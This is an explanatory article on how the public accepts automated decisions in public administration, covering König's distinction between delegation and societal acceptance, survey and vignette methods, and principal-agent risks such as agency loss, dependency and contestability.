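# Delegation and societal acceptance of automated decisions in public administration

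## What is an automated administrative decision, and how is its acceptance measured?

Automated decision-making in public administration is the use of software to make or prepare official decisions about people, such as whether a family receives childcare benefit, how much tax a homeowner owes, or whether a traveller gets a visa. Some of this software follows rules written by people, and some applies a statistical model derived from past cases. The practice predates the current interest in artificial intelligence. Scholars described partly automated social security in the United Kingdom in 1991, as Roehl recounts in *Automated decision-making and good administration* (2023), and by 2002 others were writing about Dutch student grants and traffic fines processed without an official.

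Researchers study public acceptance of automated administrative decisions separately from their legality and accuracy, because people may reject a lawful, accurate decision and tolerate a bad one. These researchers work in public administration, psychology, political science and computer science, and they often use the same word for different things.

### Administrative decisions and discretion

An administrative decision is a legally binding ruling by a public authority on what is lawful for one person or firm. A Council of Europe handbook on administrative law uses the term only for individual measures, not for general regulations. A letter telling one employee that she will receive sickness benefit is therefore an administrative decision, but the law that sets the benefit's rate is not. Some administrative decisions grant a right, such as unemployment benefit. Others impose a burden or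 withhold something, such as a building permit or parole.

Officials often have some discretion in their decisions. *Discretionary power (Administrative)*, by ACA-Europe, an association of European administrative courts, defines discretion as the margin the law leaves an authority to act or not, and to choose among several lawful outcomes the one that best serves the law's purpose. An office has considerable discretion when a rule lets it waive a repayment in cases of hardship, but none when a rule sets a fixed payment per child.

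Automation creates legal problems when a decision requires discretion. If a statute obliges an authority to weigh individual circumstances, software that cannot depart from a guideline will "fetter" that discretion, as lawyers put it. Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, reproduced in Lexmea's *VwVfG Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, allows an authority to issue a decision entirely by machine only if a legal provision permits it and the case involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgment. Even then, some judgment remains earlier in the process, because whoever turns a vague statutory phrase into code has to decide what it means for every later case.

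### Degrees of automation

Roehl describes a scale of automation with three main levels. At the lowest, the system collects data and shows them to an official. At the next, it also recommends a decision. At the highest, it issues the decision with no official involved. Many authorities also use software to sort cases. The software determines which files are processed automatically, which ones an official opens, and which tax returns are audited. People whose files it flags go through a different procedure from others, although sorting can look harmless because an official still signs the result.

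In practice, one system often works at several of these points. *Inside Algorithmic Bureaucracy* (Roehl and Crompvoets, 2025) studied four policy areas in Denmark. In illness benefits, farm subsidies and property valuation, systems issued 70 to 80 per cent of decisions without an official. They gathered the data from citizen portals and government databases, produced the decision, notified the recipient and updated the records. When a case called for discretion or essential data were missing, the system passed it to an official with suggested next steps, and the official handed it back for further processing. In the fourth area, return to work after long illness, officials handled every case and the software only suggested what to do next. So a survey question that compares "a computer" with "an official" describes the two ends of a range, while much of real administration lies in between.

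### Fixed rules and learned models

Denmark processes illness benefits with a rule-based expert system, which is software that checks a series of fixed conditions. A simplified version might check whether the applicant has a job, whether she has worked enough hours, and whether her employer reported the absence in time. If all three conditions are met, it approves payment. People write each condition, usually working from the statute.

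Property valuation for tax in Denmark, which involves about 1.7 million decisions a year, combines such rules with a learned model. In supervised machine learning, developers give a program many past examples with known answers, and the program adjusts its internal weights until its estimates come close to those answers. It then applies the weights to new cases. For houses, the inputs might be floor area, age and location, and the known answer might be the sale price. The program estimates from the data how much a feature such as a second bathroom is worth, without anyone specifying the figure.

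A mistaken rule produces the same error for everyone in the same position, and a programmer can find the line of code that causes it. A learned model may be accurate on average but far off for an unusual house, and the error can't be traced to a single line. Officials can explain a rule-based refusal by citing the condition that the applicant failed, whereas a model's estimate results from many weights combined. Roehl interviewed 43 officials and experts from inside Danish public administration, and most of the risks and opportunities they described depended on how far a decision was automated, not on the technique. Affected persons (the people whom the decisions concern) may see it differently.

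### Citizens and customers

Much research on technology acceptance concerns users, who can stop using a tool if they choose. A person affected by an automated administrative decision cannot, for example, take her tax affairs to another authority. She does not operate the system, and at most fills in a form that provides its data. The authority she faces interprets the law, knows it better than she does, and can fine her. Roehl calls this an inherent imbalance of power, and much of administrative law exists to soften it.

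Usage figures are therefore a poor measure of acceptance. A claimant may apply online only because she needs the money and has no other way to apply. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) treats trust as an attitude and reliance as observable behaviour, and notes that a person may have to rely on a system she does not much trust. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) calls this "reliance without trust". It must be common among people who deal with a benefits office.

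### Acceptance, trust, fairness and legitimacy

Suppose software at a housing office turns down a claim. A researcher could ask the claimant about acceptance, trust, perceived fairness and perceived legitimacy. Acceptance is whether she thinks the office should go on deciding claims this way. It divides into willingness to use a technology, to let it decide about oneself, and to see it spread through government. Trust is whether she would leave her next claim to the system, knowing what she could lose. Perceived fairness is whether she thinks the refusal was fair, and whether the office reached it fairly. Perceived legitimacy is the belief that an authority is entitled to decide as it does, in this case by software. Her answers might differ. For example, she may find the refusal correct and the procedure even-handed, and still believe the office had no right to let a machine refuse claims.

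Trust has the most demanding definition. *Humans, AI, and Context* (Kim, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) draws on two older definitions, one from management research and one from automation research, which both require the trusting person to be vulnerable, with something to lose. By that standard, respondents who rate an imaginary system with nothing at stake are reporting confidence, and what many studies call "trust" would not strictly count as trust. The paper also shows that trust and acceptance are only loosely linked. In interviews, 20 users of a bird identification app called it trustworthy and said they trusted it, but they checked its identifications before accepting them. Some would not use it once the interviewers raised the stakes, for instance with a sick bird at the vet or money that depended on the answer.

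*Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* (Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues, 2026) contrasts perceived fairness with the formal fairness that computer scientists usually measure, a mathematical property of a system's outputs such as equal approval rates across groups. A system can be formally fair and still seem unjust to the people it affects. The paper's framework is at an early stage and has no data to support it. It treats perceived fairness as one influence on acceptance among others, and allows that acceptance may also affect perceived fairness.

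The instruments for measuring perceived fairness and trust are weak. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 39 empirical studies. Seven measured fairness with a single question, such as how fair the decision seemed. Sixteen used scales that psychologists had built for human decisions, and none used a validated scale made for automated ones. Research on trust has a similar gap. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) cites a review of 83 papers on AI-assisted decisions, in which definitions of trust were often incomplete or absent. Starke and colleagues found one study that reported no correlation between fairness and trust, and several, from one group of researchers, that reported a positive effect.

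It also matters whether a study measures the perceived fairness of the procedure or of its outcomes, because a single question about fairness would not separate their effects. In a survey on automated university admissions that Starke and colleagues describe, students who thought the procedure fair were less inclined to leave the university, while the perceived fairness of outcomes had no such effect. The university's reputation was affected by the perceived fairness of outcomes but not by that of the procedure.

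Legitimacy is the measure that researchers most often confuse with the others. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) criticize writers on automated decisions for conflating it with public acceptance, fairness, accuracy or efficiency. They distinguish who may hold a power from how the holder uses it, and fairness concerns the second. They also distinguish whether people believe an authority is entitled to decide from whether it actually is, and surveys can measure only the belief.

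### Procedural fairness theory

Most studies of automated decisions draw, openly or not, on psychological research into why people accept rulings that go against them. In *Procedural Justice* (1975), John Thibaut and Laurens Walker reported experiments on ways of settling disputes. People judged a procedure fairer when they controlled the presentation of their own case, even if a third party controlled the verdict. Gerald Leventhal proposed in 1980 that people judge a procedure by whether it is consistent, unbiased, accurate, open to correction, attentive to the views of those affected, and ethical. Tom Tyler applied the idea to public authorities in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), which drew on interviews with Chicago residents. He argued that fair treatment by police and courts does more than favourable outcomes to sustain the legitimacy of these institutions, and with it compliance.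 The theory implies that software should do well on consistency but badly wherever people want someone to hear them out. One experiment in the review by Starke and colleagues fits this prediction. Its German and American participants rated algorithms higher for consistency and humans higher for the personal quality of the treatment.

### Vignettes, conjoints and surveys

Researchers collect most of their evidence in three formats. One is the vignette experiment, in which they write a short description of a case and vary one detail. For example, half the respondents might read that an official checked the software's refusal of a benefit, and half that nobody did, with the rest of the text identical. Because respondents are assigned to the versions at random, a systematic difference in their answers must come from that detail.

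A conjoint experiment varies many details at once. The respondent usually sees two systems side by side in a table, with rows for who decides, how often the system errs, whether there is an appeal and what it costs. She picks one, then repeats this with another pair. The effect of human review is the share of systems with review that respondents choose minus the share of systems without review that they choose, averaged over the random combinations of the other rows. If those shares were 58 and 46 per cent, the effect would be 12 percentage points. That average could come from nearly everyone slightly favouring review or from a minority who choose on that basis alone.

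An opinion survey puts the same questions to everyone, ideally to a random sample of the population. It can show how widespread a view is and who holds it. Experiments do this less well because they estimate how much a detail changes opinion, not how many citizens accept the system in their own town hall. Surveys are weak at identifying causes, and respondents have to imagine the system for themselves. In one survey that Starke and colleagues cite, 54 per cent said that AI would make a fairer decision than a human, and 33 per cent said a human would. Other studies, which named a particular task such as hiring, often found the reverse. Coverage is also narrow, since 23 of the 39 studies took place in the United States and the most common setting was criminal justice.

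Two careful tests of whether answers to invented cases predict what people do gave conflicting results. Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015), in *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, studied Swiss municipalities that until 2003 had voted by secret ballot on individual applications for citizenship. Voters received a leaflet describing each applicant. Years later the researchers showed 1,979 citizens of the same municipalities invented applicants with the same attributes, in five different formats. In the real votes, applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia had faced rejection rates 15 to 19 percentage points higher than similar Dutch applicants. People might hide such prejudice in a survey, but the survey experiments still showed the same pattern. The best format, a conjoint with paired profiles, came within 2 percentage points of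 the real effects on average.

Forster and Neugebauer (2024), in *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*, got the opposite result. They sent 3,002 fictitious applications to German employers advertising apprenticeships and recorded the replies. Eight weeks later, they asked the same employers to judge nearly identical applicants in a survey, which 480 completed. The survey answers did not match what the employers had done. The match did not improve when they excluded respondents who gave socially desirable answers or made little effort, or when they turned to a less sensitive topic.

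The most likely reason for the disagreement is that the Swiss vote already closely resembled a vignette, since voters read a short text and answered yes or no without having to give anything up. An employer who invites an applicant has to give up time and may end up with a colleague. If this is right, these experiments are decent evidence of how people would judge or vote on a system described to them, but weaker evidence of what a claimant will do after receiving a letter of refusal. She cannot decline the decision, but she can appeal, complain, vote against the government that bought the software, or stop claiming money she is entitled to. Researchers would have to check the survey answers against actions like these.

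## How does accepting delegation differ from accepting society-wide use?

A tenant may accept software deciding her own claim for rent subsidy but object to software deciding claims in every town. She accepts delegating a decision about herself, but not the society-wide use of such systems. König (2024), in *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence*, distinguishes these two kinds of acceptance from each other and from the willingness to use a technology as a tool.

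A single questionnaire can mix attitudes toward using AI oneself with attitudes toward its use across society. König points to the General AI Attitudes Scale, which Schepman and Rodway published in 2020. Some of its questions are about the respondent's own life, such as whether she would like to use AI every day, while others are about the country, such as whether AI will bring economic opportunities. Someone who doesn't want to use AI herself but expects it to enrich the country may get the same middling score as someone who is lukewarm about both.

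### Three kinds of acceptance on two axes

König's framework draws on three bodies of research, which differ in what they count as acceptance and in what they expect to produce it.

| Kind of acceptance | How the person meets the technology | What researchers measure | Main influences |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | She handles it as a tool | Intention to use it, and actual use | Usefulness, ease of use, personal costs and risks |
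| Delegation | It acts for her or decides about her | Willingness to delegate, and actual delegation | Trust, transparency, explanation, control and correction |
| Societal | It affects her as a member of society | Approval of its spread | Benefits, costs and risks for society, including effects on fairness and personal autonomy |

Some influences, such as knowledge, experience and anxiety about computers, could affect any of the three, and König does not tie them to one.

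User, delegation and societal acceptance differ in the system's distance from the person and in whether its effects are on the individual or on society. A system is close when the person operates it herself and can see how well it works, as with a translation program. It is distant when somebody else operates it, and it may have biases that she cannot see. User acceptance concerns close systems with personal effects. Delegation acceptance covers cases in which the person is more passive. Societal acceptance concerns effects on society, whatever the system's distance, because even a simple tool can change society if millions of people use it.

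A system's place on the chart depends on how people use it. König gives the example of ChatGPT, which is close to a tool when someone has it draft a letter they can check themselves, but they are delegating when they ask it for advice on a subject they do not understand. People can also have an opinion about its effect on jobs or political debate without using it.

Egocentric judgments are about how something affects oneself, and sociotropic judgments are about how it affects society. The terms come from political science research on whether people vote according to their own finances or the state of the national economy. The two kinds of judgment can also differ about AI. In one of König's examples, a person expects AI to help her career but harm the labour market as a whole.

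### Tools and their users

The user part of the framework comes from the Technology Acceptance Model, which Fred Davis proposed in the 1980s to explain why people adopt new computer programs. *Technology Acceptance Model* (Marikyan and Papagiannidis, 2023) summarizes the model's claim that people intend to use a technology if they find it useful for the task and easy to operate, and that this intention predicts use.

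The evidence for the model is good where people have a choice. *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology* (Davis, 1989) tested it in two studies. Ease of use had a correlation of 0.45 with current use in one study and 0.59 with future use in the other, and usefulness was more strongly related to use in both. *User Acceptance of Computer Technology* (1989) compared two models of this kind over 14 weeks. By the end, perceived usefulness accounted for more than half of the variation in people's intentions, and the small effect of ease of use had faded.

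A caseworker who can choose whether to open a program that recommends decisions is much like the people in these studies. The model fits a tenant badly, because she can find the online form easy to use and still reject the way the office decides. Many researchers have added trust to the model to make it fit AI. König thinks this only partly helps, because the model still describes a person who plans to use the technology and operates it.

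### Delegation and trust

Research on delegation to machines began with people who work alongside automation. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes failures from trusting automation too much and too little. Pilots trusted an autopilot and did not intervene as it crashed their Airbus A320, and the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of using them. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach her goals when she is uncertain and vulnerable. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do.

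Calibrating trust in an automated system is much harder for a tenant than for a pilot. A pilot watches the autopilot for hundreds of hours and can take the controls. A tenant may get one letter a year, from which she can't estimate the system's error rate, and she can't switch the system off.

König draws on *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) for the sources of trust. In that model, people trust others whom they believe to be competent (ability), to mean well (benevolence) and to keep to acceptable principles (integrity). The model is awkward to apply to software because Mayer and colleagues restricted their definition of trust to parties whom the trusting person sees as acting of their own will. A tenant can believe in a program's ability to add up incomes correctly, but if she also believes that it means well, she is probably thinking of the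 housing office. König's framework has room for this, since it makes trust in the organisation especially important when the affected person does not deal with the system herself.

Trust can also be hard to measure separately from acceptance of delegation. Mayer and colleagues define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which is very close to a willingness to delegate. A researcher who measures trust this way and finds that it predicts acceptance of delegation has partly measured the same thing twice. Lee and See's definition avoids most of this problem because it places trust before the intention to rely on something.

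König expects transparency, explanation and the power to correct mistakes to matter most where trust is missing, because a tenant who fully trusts the system has little reason to inspect it.

None of this settles what delegating is. Castelfranchi and Falcone (1998), in *Towards a theory of delegation for agent-based systems*, developed a theory of it for software agents, and Falcone and Castelfranchi, in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (1999), set out the definitions. They write delegation as Delegates(A B τ), meaning that A delegates task τ to B. The task is a pair, τ = (α, g), where α is an action and g is the result it should bring about. A delegates when she needs or wants B's action and makes it part of her own plan. More exactly:

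- A has the goal of achieving τ.
- She believes that B is able to achieve it and will do so in time.
- She prefers to achieve it through B, and does not intend to do it herself.

In what Falcone and Castelfranchi call weak delegation, one party, A, counts on something that another, B, would do anyway, and B need not know this. For example, a tenant may leave her renewal date out of her diary because the housing office always sends a reminder. In strict delegation, B knows that A is relying on it and accepts the task. A may specify the task completely or name only the result and leave the method to B. The same choice arises with automated decisions. Software has little to work out when a statute fixes an income limit and a payment, but a great deal when the instruction is to find claims that are probably wrong.

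Somebody may also have to check the work. A can do this herself, assign it to B or a third party, or leave the work unchecked. A tenant can rarely check how the office reached its figure, so in practice she depends on the office itself, an auditor or a court to do so.

### The delegation chain and the implicit principal

In government, delegation usually involves several steps. For example, voters entrust housing policy to a government, the government assigns rent subsidies to a housing office, and the office leaves the decisions to software. König describes this as a delegation chain, in which each further step can make it harder to hold anyone to account. Each step has a principal, who hands over a task, and an agent, who carries it out. A tenant who claims a subsidy is at both ends of the chain, as one of the millions of voters who are its first principals and as the person about whom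 the software decides.

A tenant who claims a benefit at least wants the decision. But suppose the office also uses a program to score every recipient's risk of fraud. The tenant did not ask for a score and would rather not have one. By Falcone and Castelfranchi's definition, she has not delegated the scoring, because it serves none of her goals.

Krafft, Zweig and König, in *How to regulate algorithmic decision-making* (2020), extend the idea of a principal to people affected by a system's decisions. They distinguish systems that produce results for people, such as search engines, from systems that make decisions about people, such as credit scoring or the detection of tax fraud. A person subject to the second kind of system cannot expect a favourable result, but she can expect it not to discriminate against her because of her ethnic group, and she has grounds for complaint if it does. Krafft,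 Zweig and König call her an external principal, and König later also calls her an implicit one. Her standing comes from her rights and legitimate interests and does not require a contract or request.

Krafft and colleagues add that the agent is, strictly speaking, the software together with the people who commission, design and operate it. The tenant's complaint is therefore against the housing office, and perhaps against the firm that built the scoring program. In their view, a regulator has to act on her behalf, because pursuing the complaint alone would take time and expertise that few people have, and there may be valid reasons to keep parts of the system secret, such as to stop people from gaming it.

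One could object that this stretches the word "principal" too far. Unlike a client who hires a lawyer, the tenant hired nobody and can dismiss nobody. She has legal rights against a public authority, and it is not obvious why describing them as delegation helps. The comparison is mostly useful in practice, because it draws attention to things she cannot see, such as the system's aims and the data it uses. But nobody asked her whether to delegate, so "willingness to delegate" loses its ordinary meaning, and delegation acceptance can only mean that she finds it acceptable for the system to decide about her. She also never delegates anything that a researcher could observe, so the behavioural half of König's measure is missing.

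### Risk technologies

König bases societal acceptance on research into technologies such as nuclear power, which can endanger people who never chose to use them. Much of the structure comes from *Psychological factors influencing sustainable energy technology acceptance* (Huijts, Molin and Steg, 2012), which built a general framework from earlier studies on the acceptance of energy technologies, such as windmills, carbon capture and storage, and hydrogen vehicles. Hardly anyone with an opinion on carbon storage will ever operate a storage site, so a model of users would help little.

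This framework shares many influences with the Technology Acceptance Model, including experience, social norms and perceived benefits, but the outcome is whether the public accepts society's use of the technology. The benefits and risks can also be collective. Researchers surveying opinion on nuclear power might ask whether it damages the environment, is risky for society as a whole, and helps to limit climate change. König suggests asking similar questions about AI and employment, democracy or energy consumption. Many opinion surveys had done so by 2024, but König knew of none that used an explicit model of risk technologies.

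The list would need to change for public administration. People might worry that eligible claimants will give up when they can no longer speak to anyone, or that the state will connect too many of its records. They might hope for shorter queues and equal treatment in every town. The comparison with energy also has a weakness here, because people who live near a nuclear power station know about it, but few people know how many decisions their government has automated. Respondents who approve or disapprove of the spread of such systems are often guessing how widely they are used.

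### Four opinions about one refusal

An invented case shows how the two kinds of acceptance can combine. A housing office pays a rent subsidy to tenants whose monthly income is below 2,000 euros. Its software takes each applicant's income from tax and payroll records and sends refusals without an official's involvement. In one week, it sends four tenants the same letter, refusing the subsidy because their recorded income last month was 2,060 euros.

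Ruth accepts both the delegation and the wider use. She did earn 2,060 euros and knew she was near the limit. The answer came in two days, while her sister once waited two months. She would be glad if the tax office and the school admissions office worked the same way.

Omar accepts the software for his own claim but opposes its use everywhere. The official who used to handle his claim asked intrusive questions about his divorce, so Omar prefers a program that checks only his income. But he also helps older neighbours with their paperwork, and he expects many of them to stop claiming if every office in the country replaces its staff with a website.

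Ingrid takes the opposite view. She is a freelance translator who usually earns about 1,500 euros a month, but two clients paid her in the same month. She wants an official to look at her claim because an official might see that the month was unusual. But most claimants have steady wages, and she thinks automating their claims across the country would leave officials more time for cases like hers.

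Piet rejects both delegation in his own case and society-wide use. His recorded income is correct and he does not dispute the result, but he believes a public authority should not refuse anyone help with the rent until a person has read the file.

The office would have to respond to them differently. A right to have an official reconsider the claim would satisfy Ingrid but would not help Omar's neighbours. Guaranteeing a staffed counter in every town might persuade Omar but leave Ingrid's refusal unchanged. Piet would accept only an official in every case. If the office asked all four whether they approved of its software, Omar and Ingrid might both choose the middle of the scale for unrelated reasons.

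Asking separate questions about delegation and society-wide use helps only if the same people answer both and the researcher examines the combinations of answers. Suppose that in a town of 100 tenants, 25 accept both, 25 reject both, 25 accept only delegation, and 25 accept only society-wide use. In another town, 50 tenants accept both and 50 reject both. In each town, half of the tenants accept delegation and half accept society-wide use, so a report that gave only those percentages could not show whether any tenants accept one but reject the other.

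### Where the categories overlap

König acknowledges that the boundaries are less sharp than they appear in the chart. Citizens can delegate as members of a collective. For example, voters who support a government that promises to automate all benefit decisions both hand over a task and approve of the technology's spread. A person with no influence over a system may also come to see herself as affected mainly as a member of a group. Both situations are common in public administration, so the two kinds of acceptance are probably hardest to separate there, although that is where governments would most like to distinguish them.

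Part of the problem is that the framework ties what a person accepts to her reasons for accepting it, although the two can vary independently. Piet objects to the decision about himself on a principle that covers everyone. Another tenant might favour automation throughout government because she hopes for lower taxes, which is an egocentric reason for societal acceptance. König allows for some of this, noting that personal experience may influence what people think of a technology's wider use. Questionnaires would still be better with separate questions about what people accept and why.

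The scope of a survey question also needs care. Automated decisions could cover only Omar's own claim, all the claims one office handles, all the offices in one city, all benefits in the country, or society as a whole. He approves of them only up to some point in this range. If a survey item is about "the use of AI in public services", he has to guess which scope it means.

The larger gap is that the framework has not been tested directly. *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence* is a theoretical paper that includes example survey questions for each kind of acceptance but no responses. A researcher could ask the same respondents several questions of each kind about one system and check whether the answers form separate groups. If people who accept an automated decision about themselves nearly always accept society-wide use too, the distinction would be logically correct but of little use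 in a survey. The researcher could also randomly vary one feature, such as the right to a correction, and see whether it raises delegation acceptance more than societal acceptance, as the framework implies.

For now, König relies on comparing existing studies. A system's performance seems to matter a good deal when researchers ask people how it should be designed, while trust in the organisation using it may matter more when they ask about its adoption in society. The studies also differ in their respondents and systems, so this is only weak evidence that the two kinds of acceptance have different causes.

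### An experiment on university admissions

The labels in published studies do not reliably indicate what the researchers measured. In *Algorithmically Controlled Automated Decision-Making and Societal Acceptability* (2022), Grange asked 300 North American adults, all undergraduates or people who had graduated within the previous two years, to imagine applying for a graduate programme. Each read one of four descriptions of how the university ranks its applicants. Either a computer system or a member of staff did the ranking, using either the published admission criteria or a prediction of who would complete the programme. The computer based this prediction on past admission data, and the member of staff based it on experience.

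Grange expected two things to lower acceptance. One was "uniqueness neglect", the worry that the process will overlook what is special about one's own case, which is Ingrid's complaint about the housing office. The other was a lack of procedural justice, which the survey measured with six questions on topics such as bias, consistency and the correction of mistakes.

Respondents worried more about uniqueness neglect when a computer ranked applicants (an average of 5.20 on a seven-point scale) than when a person did (4.70). Procedural justice averaged 4.20 when the ranking used published criteria and 4.02 when it used predictions, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Whether a person or a computer did the ranking also made no difference to procedural justice. The theory that software benefits from its consistency would have predicted a higher score for the computer. However, the score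 was an average over six questions, so a lower rating on something else could have offset a higher rating for consistency.

The finding about published criteria is weak because many respondents who had read about predictions evidently missed the difference that the experiment was meant to test. Grange asked respondents whether the ranking had relied only on the school's published standards. Those who had read about predictions should have disagreed, but their average answers were slightly above the middle of the scale, at 4.71 for the computer and 4.29 for the member of staff. Grange accepts that no effect may have appeared because a learned model is hard to describe in a sentence.

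People's attitude score towards the process fell by 0.37 points for each additional point of uniqueness neglect and rose by 0.71 points for each additional point of procedural justice. Uniqueness neglect accounted for about 12 per cent of the variation in attitudes and procedural justice for about 37 per cent. These links are correlations, because Grange assigned respondents to the descriptions at random but could not assign their feelings about them. People who already liked the process may have rated it as fairer for that reason.

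The paper does not directly compare attitudes towards the computer with attitudes towards the member of staff, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. The computer raised uniqueness neglect by 0.50 points. If automation affected attitudes only through that worry, and if the correlation were entirely causal, replacing the person with the computer would lower the average attitude by about 0.19 points (0.50 × 0.37) on a seven-point scale.

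Grange calls this attitude "societal acceptability". The term suits information systems research because it covers people affected by a system as well as its users. In König's terms, however, most of the experiment concerns delegation. The respondents imagined being the applicants, and the worry that differed between the computer and the person was about their own files. Nobody asked them what would happen if every university ranked its applicants by computer.

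The attitude question mixes the two kinds of acceptance. Respondents rated the process "in terms of its value to candidates and society in general", using pairs of words such as bad and good or harmful and beneficial. An applicant who thought the computer was bad for candidates but good for society had to give one answer for both. The seven ratings were highly consistent with one another (Cronbach's alpha was 0.93 out of a possible 1), so the word pairs measured much the same thing. This consistency does not reveal whether respondents were thinking of candidates, society or both.

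The sample also has a gap, which Grange noticed only afterwards. Everyone in it had been admitted to a university, so the survey missed people whom every university had rejected, and the scenario ended before any decision arrived. The data therefore include no one comparable to the tenants who received refusal letters.

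## What can go wrong when government delegates to a system, and do people mind?

A housing office that lets software decide on rent subsidies may not get the decisions it wanted. The term for this problem in principal-agent theory is agency loss, the gap between what the principal, who hands over the task, wanted and what the agent delivers. Economists developed the theory in the 1970s to analyse contracts such as those between a firm's owners and managers, and political scientists later used it to study how legislatures control the agencies that carry out their laws.

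### How agency loss arises

The theory is easiest to follow when both parties are people. Suppose the housing office has no software and pays a private firm to process its claims.

Before signing the contract, the firm knows things about itself that the office does not, for example that its staff have never dealt with freelancers' incomes. Because of this hidden information, the office may hire the wrong firm. After signing, the office cannot watch how carefully the staff read each file, a problem called hidden action. The decisions are only partial evidence of that care, since a wrong refusal could come from a careless reader or a confusing payslip.

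Neither would do much harm if the firm and the office wanted the same thing. But if the office pays per file, the firm earns more by working fast, while the office wants correct decisions.

The office can monitor the firm and penalize it for poor work. Let g be the money the firm saves by skipping its checks, p the probability that the office finds out, and s the penalty. A firm that cares only about money will do the checks if

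p × s ≥ g.

If skipping the checks saves 100,000 euros a year and the office would notice one time in five, the penalty has to be at least 500,000 euros. A smaller penalty would do if the office inspected more files, but inspections cost money too. Hiring the firm is worthwhile for the office if

S > L + M,

where S is what the office saves by not doing the work itself, M is the cost of monitoring, and L is the agency loss that remains. A sensible principal therefore accepts some agency loss, because preventing the last few errors would cost more than the errors do. In public administration, though, much of L falls on other people. A tenant whom the firm wrongly refuses loses her subsidy, and unless she complains, the office's accounts may even look better for it.

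In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz compared two ways of monitoring to police patrols and fire alarms. In a police patrol, an office inspects a sample of files on its own initiative. If it relies on fire alarms, it waits for tenants to complain, which is cheaper but works only if tenants can recognize a mistake and have the means to object.

### Does software fit the theory?

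In a 2005 review, the political scientist Gary Miller listed six assumptions of the standard model, which researchers now also apply to AI in government:

- The agent's actions affect what the principal gets.
- The principal sees the outcome but not the actions.
- The agent's preferences differ from the principal's.
- The principal has consistent goals and moves first, by offering a contract.
- Both sides know how the situation works, so the principal can predict how the agent will respond to any contract.
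- The principal can insist on the contract that suits it best, and the agent can only accept or refuse.

The office's software clearly affects the outcome, since it determines whether a tenant gets her money. The assumption about what the principal can see applies less well, because software has no effort to conceal. The office can record every step and run the same invented claim through the software a thousand times, which it couldn't reasonably ask of a caseworker. If the software is a learned model, however, the office may still be unable to tell why a claim failed. The office also can't tell from a refusal alone whether it was correct, because a wrongful refusal looks like a rightful one until somebody checks the file.

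The assumption about preferences is harder to defend, because software has no interests. A program can still go wrong if someone writes instructions that don't capture what the office wanted. Suppose the office orders a model to find claims that are likely to be wrong, and the developers train it on past investigations. If investigators mostly looked into single parents, the records will mostly contain errors by single parents, and the model may flag single parents too often. Penalties cannot deter the program, so the inequality above applies only to people, such as the developers who skipped a test or the manager who approved the result.

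Some scholars still apply the theory to software. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) uses the economics of principal-agent problems and the common law of agency to analyse AI systems that plan and carry out complex tasks with little human involvement. The comparison suits such systems fairly well because they choose their own means, unlike a program that only compares an income with a limit of 2,000 euros.

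*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) instead treats AI systems as part of a bureaucracy's structure. If officials design them carefully, the systems support the moral agency of individual bureaucrats and have no moral status of their own. An office's software would then be more like its forms and filing rules than its staff. This description seems more accurate for a program with fixed rules. Principal-agent theory is still useful for describing the people around the program, who, unlike the program, have interests and know things that others don't.

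An office may also struggle to predict what a system will do and to bargain with the firm that supplies it. In the standard model of delegation, the agent knows something that the principal does not. But perhaps nobody, including the firm that built it, knows how a learned model will treat an unusual claim, in which case the office cannot find out by writing a better contract. The office may also be unable to dictate the contract. If only one firm can maintain the software that holds ten years of housing records, that firm can refuse to agree to the penalty of 500,000 euros and still keep the work.

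Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, describe a related problem in digital markets. An AI system that works for a user may also reflect the objectives of its developer, a platform or an advertiser, whom they call "shadow principals". A government's supplier could have a similar influence, for instance by favouring a design that only its own engineers can modify. The government office might not notice until it wanted to change supplier.

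Citizens are the most distant principals in König's delegation chain. They do not see the contract with the software firm, and their main sanction is an election that is also about many other issues. If the chain had three steps and each agent delivered 90 per cent of what its principal wanted, voters would get about 73 per cent (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). *New development* (2026), an article on principal-agent problems in governments that use AI, links "delegation drift" to wider information gaps and misaligned goals, and warns that new gaps in accountability follow.

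The multiplication assumes that every step adds a loss, which need not be true. Mood, prejudice and favouritism can affect caseworkers' decisions, so a program that applies the statute as written may come closer to what the legislature wanted. This is the theory's best argument for automation. According to Sandri and Novelli, researchers who study AI and democracy agree that AI amplifies existing democratic problems rather than creating entirely new ones. Sandri and Novelli use principal-agent theory because researchers lack a way to compare the risks and find where democratic control is most likely to fail.

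### Assessability, dependency and contestability

In 2025, three researchers used the theory to identify three risks of delegating public tasks to AI, then tested whether people in the United Kingdom mind them.

Assessability is how well people can understand the way a system reaches its decisions. It is low if the model is too complex to follow or if the supplier keeps its workings secret. Administrators may then understand the system no better than citizens do, and the government, as principal, cannot monitor it effectively because it cannot tell good decisions from bad ones.

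A government becomes dependent on a system when it can no longer take the task back. A housing office that automates its claims needs fewer caseworkers, and after some years the people who knew how to assess a freelancer's income have retired or found other jobs. The office could switch the software off, but nobody would be left to do the work. In principal-agent terms, the agent (the software) has become so much more competent than the principal (the office) that the office can no longer direct or dismiss it.

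Contestability is people's ability to challenge a decision and get it corrected. Formal rights are not enough if the officials who should hear objections have no time or simply trust the software. A loss of contestability also harms the government, because officials learn about problems from complaints. If people give up objecting, officials may take their silence as evidence that the system works.

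These risks can occur separately. An office may depend completely on a program that is short, has published rules and can be fully assessed. The risks can also reinforce one another, since an office without experienced staff will have trouble understanding the software and dealing with objections.

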